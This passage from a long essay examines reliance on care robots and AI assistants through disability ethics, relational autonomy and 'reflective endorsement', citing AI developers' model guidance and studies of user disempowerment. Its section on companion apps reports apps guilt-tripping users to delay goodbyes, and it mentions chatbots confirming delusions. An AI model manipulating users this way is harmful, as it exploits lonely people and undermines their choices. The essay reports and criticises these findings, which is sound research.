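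There is the least evidence for people with progressive conditions. Gustafsson and colleagues excluded people with severe cognitive dysfunction, and the protocol for the Dutch trial, *Effects, costs and feasibility of the 'Stay Active at Home'*, excludes anyone who is bedbound or has serious cognitive problems. *Implementing reablement for community dwelling people with dementia* reports encouraging results, including better physical functioning, but from only one client. With dementia or Parkinson's disease, the aim is usually to keep an ability for longer, and the right amount of help increases over time. An assistant that has learned to do less must therefore also be able to do more again, and must not mistake a worsening illness for a lack of effort.

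Brian Marquis's robot already leaves the washing to him and only prompts him to do it. While the prompts work, he keeps washing himself, which he can still do and wants to do. If his dementia progresses, he may hear the prompt and no longer know how to begin. More prompting would not help then, and he would need Brenda or an aide in the bathroom with him.

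## The view that dependence is normal and the relationship needs care

Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, argues that everyone depends on others in childhood and illness, and may do so again through disability, so a disabled person's need for a carer is an ordinary part of human life. On this view, if Brian Marquis comes to need Brenda in the bathroom with him, that should not count against him, although people who want assistants to do less would regard it as a loss even if nobody could have prevented it. People who resent help, on this view, mostly resent how others arrange and judge it, and an assistant should try to improve both.

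### Kittay on carers and farmers

The philosopher Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who was 40 when Kittay wrote and cannot speak, read or walk without assistance. Sesha loves music, bathing and good food. No device or training will make her independent, so a theory that ties dignity to independence excludes her. Kittay thinks such a theory also neglects carers. The independent living movement wanted disabled people to direct their attendants, and Kittay asks what happens to those attendants if they are only instruments of someone else's independence.

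Kittay explains why, if everyone is dependent, needing a carer still feels worse than needing a farmer. We seldom meet the farmers who feed us, because we buy their food from a shop. A carer is in the room and has power over details of life that people usually share only with those closest to them, and the person receiving care may have to plead for what she needs. Where people treat independence as normal, they also look down on needing care.

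The comparison with farmers suggests a practical remedy. A shopper who dislikes one grocer can go to another, but a woman whose only aide comes from seven to half past has no one else to help her. A machine that gave her a second way to get to the toilet would reduce the aide's power over her, even if she still preferred the aide.

It is harder to show that people would resent help less if society thought better of dependence. Kittay mentions the comedian Richard Pryor, who called multiple sclerosis the best thing ever to happen to him because needing someone's help to cross a room had taught him to trust people. But a famous comedian could presumably choose his helpers. The hearing-aid studies give the idea some support, since many participants feared looking old or stupid. Still, a proud man might hate having his shoes tied even if nobody thought less of him.

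### Relational autonomy

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited a collection called *Relational Autonomy* in 2000. The term refers to a family of views on which people's relationships shape their ability to run their own lives. On causal versions, other people build or damage the skills and confidence that someone needs in order to decide. On constitutive versions, having certain relationships is part of being autonomous, so a contented servant who is never allowed to contradict his master would lack autonomy however carefully he reasons.

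Suppose a man's family has answered for him ever since his stroke. When his assistant asks what he wants for lunch, he says he doesn't mind. An assistant that only took orders would choose something for him. On a relational account, he may be out of practice at making his own choices, so the assistant should offer him small ones and wait for an answer, and his daughter should stop answering before he does.

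People could use the same reasoning to dismiss a refusal. If a woman turns down a stairlift because she has learned to find such things shameful, her son might say that the refusal isn't really hers and have one installed. That would still be paternalism, even if he justified it by appealing to her autonomy. Relational autonomy is safer as a reason to change her circumstances, for instance by introducing her to a neighbour who likes his stairlift, than as a reason to overrule her.

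Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analysed 90 papers about the social side of assistive technology and found that this research tends to equate autonomy with independence. They want designers to ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" They also warn against the opposite mistake of embracing mutual help uncritically, which can end in people being pressured into relying on others.

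### Finding the door

Interdependence means that people rely on one another, and on devices and surroundings, with help going in more than one direction. Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018), in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, brought the idea from disability activism into the design of assistive technology. They ask designers to look at the relations between people, devices and places, and to notice when people are giving and receiving several kinds of help at once. They also want designers to recognise the work disabled people do to create access, and to question ranking people by ability. They offer interdependence as a complement to independence, "not a prescription".

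One of their cases is William and Emily, a couple with visual impairments who go shopping with Emily's guide dog. *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design* (Bennett, 2020) includes a transcript of a couple with these names trying to leave a pharmacy. William has some sight and uses a white cane, and Emily has had little sight since birth.

They are lost among the aisles, with William in front. He agrees to let Emily find the door only after she has asked three times. She and the dog take the lead. William notices that they have ended up among the perfumes. Emily keeps telling the dog to find the door, and it leads them to the door and stops. Emily waits for the door to open by itself, but William sees that it isn't automatic, walks round her and holds it open. Emily laughs that a door has stumped them, and pats the dog.

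An assessment of what each person can do alone would record that William didn't find the exit and Emily didn't open the door, but not how they got out. A navigation app that took over as soon as William hesitated would probably have been quicker, but it would have left Emily and the dog with nothing to do.

Another case in the 2018 paper involves three colleagues in a government office, one blind, one hard of hearing and one a wheelchair user. Abby pushed Crissy's wheelchair while Crissy described what was around them. Abby spent six years building relationships with non-disabled colleagues, and eventually a whole team began producing accessible PDFs. The case shows that a person who needs help can also change how others work.

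These people could give a good deal of help, which makes their cases easier than many in home care. Someone confined to bed after a stroke may have few ways to return help and be painfully aware of it. Kittay says that Sesha reciprocates through her joy and love, though "not in the same coin". That may satisfy a mother, but a retired builder receiving care might want to give something more practical in return.

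Working together doesn't guarantee equality either. Bennett also describes Joseph, who is blind, returning a trolley to a church with his sighted guide, Gwen. Gwen gave the directions, and they began wheeling it back out by mistake. Joseph followed for a while, then asked where they were going. Although they were close friends, Gwen did most of the directing.

### Designing for give and take

An assistant can let its user help someone else. Robbie spends the day telling Brian what to do for his own good, but it could also pass on a request from Brenda, who uses a wheelchair, to fetch a pan from a high shelf if he can do so safely. The errand would help her and give him some exercise, and it might ease any feeling of being a burden. Brian should be free to refuse, because turning the errand into compulsory therapy would defeat the purpose of letting him help.

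An assistant also has to recognise when people are already doing something together. In *The Care Work of Access*, Bennett, Rosner and Taylor (2020) imagine a blind person out for a stroll with a friend. The person's navigation aid describes the friend as a passerby on the left and recommends a faster route. A kitchen robot could make the same mistake if lunch was late and it hurried a couple who were making soup together. It could instead hold the pan or stay out of the way.

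The carer may need help too. In the interview *Disability, dependency, and care*, Kittay discusses doulia, her term for supporting people so that they can care for others. The term comes from the doula, who looks after a new mother while the mother looks after her baby. Robbie does something similar when it frees Brenda to go shopping. But a tool that supports carers can easily become a tool for reporting to them, so Brian should know what Robbie passes on and have a say in it.

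Finally, designers can avoid devices that mark the user out. A speaker that keeps the whole household's shopping list attracts less attention than one that speaks only to Grandad about his tablets. Bennett discusses the thick-handled OXO vegetable peeler, which the company says its founder made for his wife, Betsey Farber, who had arthritis. People with no trouble gripping things buy it too, so using it doesn't reveal a disability. But the company's story leaves out Farber's contribution. She later said she would probably be remembered for having arthritis, although the comfortable handles were her idea.

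### What caregivers thought of four robots

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, August 2026) compares how 298 people with professional experience or affiliation in health care judge such machines. Of these participants, 152 were in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs and assist with walking. They rated every robot on seven-point scales and could answer open questions about its ethics.

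Overall ratings were high, averaging between 5.5 and 6.6 for each robot in each group. Intentions to use the robots within the next two years were much lower, between 3.5 and 4.9, and lowest in Mexico and Chile, where participants often mentioned cost. They judged the walking robot, a wearable exoskeleton, the most ethical of the four, though it led the others by at most about a third of a point.

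Comments about capability were mixed. Many participants praised the exoskeleton for helping patients move and live more autonomously. Others feared that relying too much on robots would create a new dependence on technology, weaken caregiving skills and leave people isolated. Worries about the vital-signs robot were largely about staff. One participant thought that nurses would become "lazier" and that trainees might no longer learn to take the measurements themselves. If nurses can't take blood pressure by hand, their patients depend on the machine too.

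The participants were care workers judging videos, not the people the robots would lift or monitor. *Depending on Independence*, a disabled user's account, gives firmer evidence that a device can both add and remove abilities. A mechanism for moving from wheelchair to bed eroded a physical skill that the writer had worked hard to gain, and smart thermostats failed dangerously in winter. But early speech-recognition software unexpectedly retrained the writer's handwriting.

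People who regard dependence as normal wouldn't automatically reject a machine because it creates a new dependence. They would want to know who controls it and who can help when it fails. The caregivers' worry about isolation is more serious on this view, because a patient who gains a robot but loses the people around her has lost the relationships that most need protecting.

### Can a machine take part in care?

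*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that a robot can't have a real relationship with anyone. Friends and even pets make demands that come from needs of their own, often at inconvenient times. A robot has no needs, so its user can't owe it anything or do it a favour. Designers can make a robotic pet sulk when its owner neglects it, but part of its appeal is that the owner can switch it off.

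They also argue that a helper's obedience isn't enough for autonomy. When a resident tells a cleaner where to put her chair, another person gives moral weight to her wishes. A robot might put the chair in the same place without giving her that recognition. This argument resembles the constitutive version of relational autonomy because it treats other people's respect as part of exercising autonomy.

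In 2011 the philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a related worry about carers. They develop empathy and learn reciprocity by looking after others, and may lose the chance to do so if machines take over. She also acknowledged that robots could relieve overburdened carers enough for them to keep caring.

Someone who values interdependence can accept most of this. Kittay distinguishes the labour of care from the attitude of care, and holds that the labour without the attitude isn't good care. A machine therefore couldn't provide good care by itself. But it can do some of the labour within a relationship between people, as Robbie does when it prompts Brian to wash while Brenda still cares about how he is. An assistant that pretended to be lonely to make its user feel needed would be deceiving him, whereas Brian would really be helping Brenda if he fetched her pan.

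The argument about recognition is weaker where human carers give little of it. The Dutch nurse who forced a slipper onto a resident's foot could have respected the resident's wishes but didn't. A robot that left the resident in bed would have been better for her that morning, even if it had no respect for anyone. Londoño and colleagues found that participants often thought a robot could spare patients embarrassment when they need physical help, though some feared that being moved by a machine would feel undignified. Still, someone whose wishes only machines obeyed would lack recognition from other people, which matters and which better software wouldn't provide.

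### Interdependence as an excuse for staff cuts

A care home could use talk of mutual support to justify employing fewer people. Sparrow and Sparrow report that staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and they expect managers to replace staff with robots whatever the designers intend. Some residents would then lose their only regular company, the person who washes them or cleans their room. Sharkey and Sharkey (2014), in *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*, warn that a robot may hold someone's hand but cannot empathise.

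Disabled activists have warned about the language of interdependence. During the 2019 wildfires and power cuts in California, they raised money for generators and air purifiers and gave them to people who needed them to stay alive. Bennett recounts that Stacey Milbern, one of the organisers, objected to romanticising this effort because doing so excused institutions from their responsibilities. Yildiz and Gerling (2026), in *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI*, reviewed 70 papers on accessible technology and found that many invoke interdependence without clearly defining it. They also report the fear that the word blurs the difference between the mutual reliance of non-disabled people and the dependence that others impose on disabled people.

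Kittay points out that people have also promoted independence to save money. The Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination, refers to billions of dollars in "unnecessary expenses resulting from dependency and nonproductivity". Governments like reablement partly for the same reason. Giving up the language of interdependence would therefore not protect anybody's aide from cuts. Kittay herself calls for public support for both disabled people and their carers, so a manager who cited her to cut staff would be misusing her argument, though that wouldn't stop the manager from doing it.

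The Sparrows' prediction is also less certain than they suggest. They doubt that robots will save much money, since care workers earn so little, and if they are right, managers have less reason to replace staff with robots. One caregiver in the 2026 comparison noted that staff would still have to watch the robot that helps patients into bed. Replacement would become more attractive if robots were cheaper and more reliable.

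The Sparrows would accept robots that help staff lift residents or carry trays, as long as staff numbers and hours of care do not fall. A care home could check this by recording how much time people spend with each resident before and after a robot arrives. The comparison is harder at home. Brenda couldn't find enough aides, so Robbie may not have replaced anyone. The hours of human help the couple need would be a better standard than the hours they had, because comparing with the hours they had could make almost any robot look harmless when aides are scarce.

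## The view that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it

On this view, an assistant may let people rely on it in any way they would approve of after thinking it over with good information, and it should avoid encouraging any reliance they would reject. Brian Marquis, for example, relies on a robot to remind him to wash, and he is glad of it. Someone who wants assistants to do less would ask whether the robot is making him lose a skill, and someone who agrees with Kittay would ask what it does for Brenda. A simpler answer is that the reliance is his, so his considered opinion of it should decide.

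### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic adopted a version of this standard for its Claude models in January 2026, in a description of the character it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says that Claude should not foster excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, so Claude can just write it unless they have said they want to get better at programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. The standard was still on Anthropic's website in late November 2026.

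The standard has no built-in preference for independence. Gerben DeJong, who objected to people wasting their energy on dressing alone, could have accepted it.

But Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude to be careful where it "can reasonably infer" that dependence isn't in someone's interest, and a person's interests can differ from what he endorses. Suppose a widower decides, after careful thought, that he would rather spend his evenings talking to a chatbot than go back to his bridge club. If the club would be better for him, the text gives Claude one reason to accept his decision and another to doubt it. Askell and Carlsmith mostly leave such conflicts to Claude's judgement because they expect fixed rules to fail in situations nobody foresaw.

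OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes guidance for its models called the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 version forbids any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful contact with other people. If a user says he is lonely, the model may offer to talk, but it may not say it wishes it could hold him. If a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, the model should help her think it through instead of answering for her. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the rule discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

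OpenAI placed this rule at the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users, including the widower, can switch it off. If his evenings with the chatbot are making him less interested in seeing people, the model should not go along with this, however carefully he has thought about it. The rule is paternalistic towards him, but it protects people who approve of the relationship only because the chatbot has changed what they want.

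OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Human agency is one of the five values in the new version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

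The new version also addresses reflection, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond if he saw consequences he had overlooked or had a chance to think, and to point out, for instance, that he may regret sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

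A care assistant may not behave as either company's text describes. Both companies admit that their models don't always match these descriptions. A firm that builds a robot on one of the models can add its own instructions, and Anthropic wrote its text for general-purpose Claude models, not for those it builds for specialised uses.

### Desires about desires

The idea of endorsing one's own desires owes most to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he pointed out that people have desires about their desires. He imagined two addicts who both crave a drug and will both take it. One is happy with his craving, while the other hates it and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean instead. Frankfurt called a desire of this kind a second-order volition, and thought that the unwilling addict does not take the drug of his own free will.

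In the 1970s, Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about dementia) built an account of autonomy on a similar idea. He held that people are autonomous when they identify with the desires that move them and have come to do so without manipulation or deception. One of his examples was Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Odysseus gave up his freedom for a while as part of his own plan.

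Dworkin later changed his mind about identification. If autonomy only required people to approve of what moves them, a man could become more autonomous just by learning to like the desires he already acts on. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin instead defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. The revision matters for care assistants because a man who resents an assistant he can't get rid of could end the conflict by deciding that he likes it, and the earlier view would count this as a gain in autonomy.

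Another objection, raised by Gary Watson in 1975, is that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should be decisive. Suppose a man wants help with his shoes but wishes he didn't, because his father taught him that men manage alone. Frankfurt's scheme seems to give priority to his wish not to want help. But on reflection the man might decide that his father was wrong, which is a reason to ask what he thinks of his pride as well as the help.

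The attitudes of Frankfurt's addicts are real, whereas Askell and Carlsmith ask what a person *would* endorse, which somebody has to guess. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to know what others "really" want can bully them in the name of their real selves. The standard is fairly safe when it is used to keep an assistant from encouraging reliance that a person would reject, but it becomes dangerous if the assistant uses it to dismiss a refusal because the person would have agreed if he had thought harder.

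### A man who hates his reminders

Suppose Arthur is 81, has a weak heart and lives alone. A speaker in his kitchen tells him to take his tablets at eight in the morning and six in the evening. He hates it and tells it to shut up, but he usually takes the tablets. He badly wants to stay in his own house, and he knows he spent part of last winter in hospital after missing doses.

Arthur's anger doesn't prove that he would reject the reminders on reflection, since people can dread the dentist and still book an appointment. He probably hates *needing* reminders, and he may never accept that need, but the standard doesn't require him to. If a friend asked whether he wanted the reminders to stop, he might well say no, though crossly. Part of him wants to ignore the speaker, but he wants his desire to take the tablets to prevail. If so, he endorses his reliance even though he isn't grateful for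 it, and an assistant that treated his swearing as a refusal would let him down.

Approving of two reminders to take his tablets doesn't commit him to prompts about drinking water, and he may accept a reminder but not a loud voice announcing it in front of his grandson. His approval also depends on what he knows. Perhaps his pharmacist could move him to a single morning dose in a marked box, which he could manage by himself. If nobody has told him this, his approval of the evening reminder is based on a mistake about his options.

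Arthur might also say calmly that he wants no more reminders. The assistant could mention last winter and ask whether he means tonight or for good. After that it should stop, because a prediction that he will regret his decision is no substitute for the decision itself. People who think a refusal settles the matter would agree, but those who would press him to accept help for the sake of his wellbeing might not.

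The standard differs more sharply from both views when the person refuses nothing. Arthur's neighbour Joan loves her assistant. She asks it what to wear, whether to ring her sister and what to say when she does, and she has not refused a suggestion in months. She might be dismayed if she saw how seldom she now decides for herself, or she might not care because she never enjoyed deciding. She would seem equally satisfied in either case, so the assistant could not tell from her satisfaction whether she would endorse her reliance on it.

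### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to look for people in Joan's position. It analysed 1.5 million real exchanges with the chatbot on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

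A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For beliefs, a case is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information. For value judgements, it is severe if the user systematically hands her moral decisions to the chatbot, and for actions, if she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The larger model separately graded reliance, emotional attachment, vulnerability and treating the chatbot as an authority, which the researchers think could make disempowerment more likely.

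| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, health care and wellness | About 5% |
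| The same, software development | Under 1% |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software. A care assistant would deal with health, companionship and daily routine, so the rates for conversations about relationships and health are a better guide for its developers.

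Sharma and colleagues do not think that losing a skill necessarily disempowers anyone. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The loss matters only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. By this test, Arthur loses nothing important if he forgets his tablet times because the speaker reminds him, but he would if he stopped noticing that his ankles were swelling because he assumed the assistant would warn him.

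Someone who wants assistants to do less would answer that satellites can fail. If the service ends and Arthur no longer knows his own tablets, he will be in trouble. Sharma and colleagues' definition concerns what happens to a person, not what they can do, so by that definition nothing would be wrong until the speaker stopped working. The endorsement standard is better here because a person thinking with good information would take that risk into account. Arthur might decide to keep a written list of his tablets by the kettle.

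The grades for reliance also fit care badly. A user counts as severely reliant if he cannot function without the AI. In one group of such conversations, people asked whether to shower or eat first, and said that their brains couldn't hold structure alone. Brian Marquis could say the same as an accurate description of his brain injury, and his robot tells him when to have lunch. For a disabled person, the grade may mostly reflect the disability. The researchers do not count reliance as disempowerment.

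The figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they missed anyone who acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it outside that conversation. They therefore think the true numbers for actual disempowerment are probably at least as high as their counts. Other chatbots, and the Claude models released since, may behave differently.

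### Approval in the moment

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whether the disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, presumably without knowing that the beliefs were false.

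Ratings were well below average when users had already acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message the chatbot had drafted and then feeling that it "wasn't me". The researchers often identified these cases by the regret users expressed, so low ratings are expected almost by definition and are weak evidence that people rate a chatbot lower once they reflect.

The high ratings don't prove that people would reject these exchanges on reflection either. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and a person can endorse deferring. Joan may like having an adviser. But the ratings do show that we cannot use approval in the moment to tell whether people would endorse their reliance.

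A user's approval is evidence that they would endorse their reliance only to the extent that users who would reject it respond differently, so a thumbs-up may be weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of an assistant's users would endorse its reminders on reflection, and that 90% of these users give it a thumbs-up, as do 70% of the others. The chance that a user who gives a thumbs-up would endorse the reminders is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.14), or 84%, only slightly above the original 80%. Suppose instead that users are asked at a quiet moment whether they want to renew the reminders, and that 90% of those who would endorse them say yes, but only 30% of the others do. The chance that a user who says yes would endorse the reminders is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or 92%.

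Companies use ratings like these to train their models, often through a preference model, which predicts which reply people would like better. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest barely changed how often disempowering replies appeared. Training on what users like is therefore unlikely to remove the problem unless developers also measure how users later feel about their reliance.

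### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Some companies have a reason not to find out whether users would endorse relying on their products. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had software pose as users of six popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In more than a third of these farewells, the app used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for going, hinting at something he would miss, or carrying on as though he couldn't leave without permission.

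The researchers then tried such messages on 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, the most effective messages increased their activity by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A man who stays ten minutes to argue with the chatbot appears in the company's records as an engaged customer, so long sessions are no better evidence of endorsement than thumbs-ups.

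The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so they may eventually cost a company money, just as an assistant that presses too hard may lose its users. That is less reassuring for a housebound person who has no one else to talk to. The experiments tested short chats with the general public, and an older woman who has talked to the same companion every day for a year might be easier to keep on the app, or quicker to notice the tactics. One of the six apps, designed for mental wellness, used none of them, so companies can avoid them.

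Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return to it because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. One practical test for a care companion is how it responds when its owner says she is going to see her sister. If it acts hurt until she stays, any fondness she later expresses for it fails Gerald Dworkin's early condition that endorsement must not result from manipulation.

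### Preferences that fit the options

People can also come to endorse something without anybody manipulating them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, because people fit what they want to what they can get, often without noticing. Imagine a woman on the fourth floor whose lift has been broken for a year. She now says she never much cared for going out and that her assistant is company enough. She is sincere and may well have thought about it, but she might say something else if the lift worked.

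Poor options can also make people resent help that they would otherwise accept. Arthur's funder may offer only one device, which talks loudly and reports missed doses to his daughter. He might not mind being reminded if he could choose a wristband that buzzed and sent no reports. A developer who blamed his anger on pride would miss the device's part in causing it.

The idea of adaptive preferences can easily become another way to ignore disabled people. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to explaining away disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as an adaptive preference, because anyone who does so must already assume that disability makes a life worse, which is what their testimony calls into question. Dresser's observation that people with dementia often adapt to a life they once dreaded raises the same difficulty. Such a person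 may have settled for less, or may have found the life better than she expected.

Elster offers a partial test. A preference that reverses when the lost option comes back was probably adaptive, whereas one learned from experience tends to last. Repairing the lift would be the best way to find out whether the woman on the fourth floor really prefers to stay in. Her assistant can't repair it, but it can offer to press the landlord to do so or to find a neighbour with a stair-climbing chair. If she can get out and still prefers to stay in, there is much less reason to doubt her preference.

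Nobody can give Arthur back the memory he had at 50, so he can only say whether he wants reminders given the memory he has now. If he does want them, that still counts as endorsement, provided that the assistant doesn't present limits chosen by a funder or manufacturer as if they were as fixed as his memory loss.

### What could count as endorsement

An agreement made in advance would be better evidence than ratings or hours of use. On a good morning, Arthur could decide with a nurse or a friend which tablets the assistant should mention, how often, in what voice and in front of whom. They could also decide what it should do when he tells it to shut up. He might say that it should try once more after ten minutes and then leave him alone. When he swears at it, the assistant could then follow his own instruction instead of guessing what he really wants.

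He can't know in advance what living with the speaker is like, so his first agreement should be short. He could review it after a month, once he has used the speaker, and then every few months. Each kind of help needs its own question, because someone who values the tablet reminders may go along with the exercise prompts only to avoid a fuss. The questions should also mention alternatives, such as the marked pill box, since "Are you happy with your reminders?" invites a polite yes.

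Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could check in with their users from time to time, as people do in human relationships. This would cost little and would reach people who have nobody else to check in on them. But when an assistant asks whether its user still wants it, the company that wrote the question may lose a subscription if the answer is no. Someone without a stake in the answer should sometimes ask instead. His daughter may not be suitable, because she sleeps better when the speaker is on.

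The assistant could stop the exercise prompts for a week, with Arthur's consent, and see whether he asks for them back. This can reveal more than asking him whether he wants them. The assistant should not try it with reminders for his heart tablets, because missing those is riskier than missing exercise. For the same reason, if he ignores a review altogether, the exercise prompts could lapse until he renews them, while the tablet reminders continue until somebody has spoken to him.

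An advance agreement about care can outlast the circumstances it was made for, a problem Odysseus did not face. He knew roughly when the Sirens would sing and that the danger would soon pass, so his crew could safely ignore him until then. Arthur's reminders may go on for years, during which his illness, his tablets and his opinions may all change. An angry "stop" at six o'clock should end that evening's reminder, subject to what he has agreed. If he repeats it calmly the next morning, he has changed his mind and the agreement is over. Any instruction he gives the assistant to insist should expire unless he renews it.

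Behaviour can justify an earlier review. Arthur might unplug the speaker whenever friends visit, or take his tablets on time only when his daughter is there. Both have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to ask him whether he objects, not to conclude that he does. Looking for such signs also means monitoring him. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values would be less likely to distort them, but it would also have to record what Arthur cares about and how often he falls short of it. He may be willing to rely on a machine for his tablets but not want it to study him, in which case it will have to rely on what he tells it.

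## Whether being helped hurts, and whether a machine helper changes that

The five views disagree about values and about three factual questions: whether being helped hurts, how much control people want when a machine acts for them, and what happens when help stops. If help in itself makes people miserable, anyone who wants an assistant to keep reminding Arthur to take his tablets must weigh his misery against the tablets' benefit. If the hurt comes mainly from clumsy or condescending help, designers can reduce it, and Kittay's idea that people resent how others arrange and judge their care becomes more plausible. Arthur might feel like less of a nuisance when a smart speaker reminds him than when his daughter does, or he might find it more humiliating to need reminders from a machine.

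### How many people find help distressing

Helping distress means negative feelings about being helped. Newsom and Schulz (1998), in *Caregiving from the recipient's perspective*, studied it in 276 people with physical disabilities, aged nearly 77 on average, whose husbands or wives looked after them. Almost 40% reported some emotional distress. It was more common among people with low self-esteem or a fatalistic outlook. Among those who received a lot of help, marital conflict made it more likely. Helping distress also predicted depression as much as a year later.

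That last result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that help made anyone depressed. Depression often develops slowly, and a man may hate his wife's help because he is already becoming depressed and starting to hate most things.

*Another Side to Caregiving*, Newsom's review of the research a year later, gives a higher figure, reporting that as many as two thirds of physically impaired older adults who get help with activities such as dressing, cooking or climbing stairs react negatively to some of it. A woman who enjoys her husband's cooking but can't bear him tying her shoes would count towards the two thirds, so people in this group may still welcome most of the help they get.

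The way a spouse helps seems to matter a lot. In *Perceptions and implications of received spousal care*, Martire, Schulz and colleagues (2003) asked 91 people about the amount, timing and manner of their spouse's help. Those who received poorer care had more symptoms of depression a year later and felt less in control of their lives. This held after the researchers accounted for the person's level of disability, the quality of the marriage and how the caregiver was feeling. Much of the harm that people attribute to help in general may therefore come from poor help.

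Newsom's review notes that some findings don't fit the usual theories of why people dislike help, and suggests drawing on research on social support and conflict. A wife who tells her husband for the fourth time to take his tablets may be continuing an argument that began decades before he needed them. A smart speaker has no such history with him, which could be an advantage.

Some people may mind help much more than others. In *Gender Moderates the Effects of Independence and Dependence Desires*, Nagurney, Reich and Newsom questioned 63 men and 55 women aged 60 or over who were married and needed help with at least one daily activity. Among men who strongly wanted to be independent, those who received more support were more depressed and had lower self-esteem. Men who cared less about independence did not show this pattern, and neither did women.

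Nagurney and colleagues' results don't establish that help harms proud men, because they questioned each person only once and sicker people get more help. A proud man may be depressed because he can no longer drive, and his neighbours may do his shopping for the same reason. The researchers did allow for health, but only through four general questions, such as whether the person got sick more easily than others. They measured the wish for independence with just two statements. Their measure of support also combined shopping, company in a crisis and advice, so it can't show which of these the men minded. That makes the results hard to apply to an assistant that mostly gives advice and reminders.

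### Self-threat and unasked help

Many psychologists explain such reactions by self-threat, the feeling that an event casts doubt on one's competence or independence. Suppose a man is slowly buttoning his coat and his son reaches over to do it. The son has evidently judged that his father can't manage, and the father now has to wonder whether that is true. He can protect his opinion of himself by pushing the hand away, or by deciding that his son is a busybody. If he had asked for help, he would have learned nothing new about himself from getting it. Asking also fits the ordinary exchange of favours, in which the person who receives one expects to return it.

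*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) tested whether AI has the same effect. In the first experiment, 761 American employees imagined preparing a presentation for a client. They either asked for help or saw a pop-up message that began "Hey, let me help you with this". The helper was ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. The second experiment, with 571 employees, used an invented PowerPoint assistant that helped on request, offered to help, or sent a draft presentation unasked. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and how willing they were to accept the help.

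| Helper and type of help | Self-threat (1 to 7) | Willingness to accept (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint assistant, asked | 2.47 | 5.38 |
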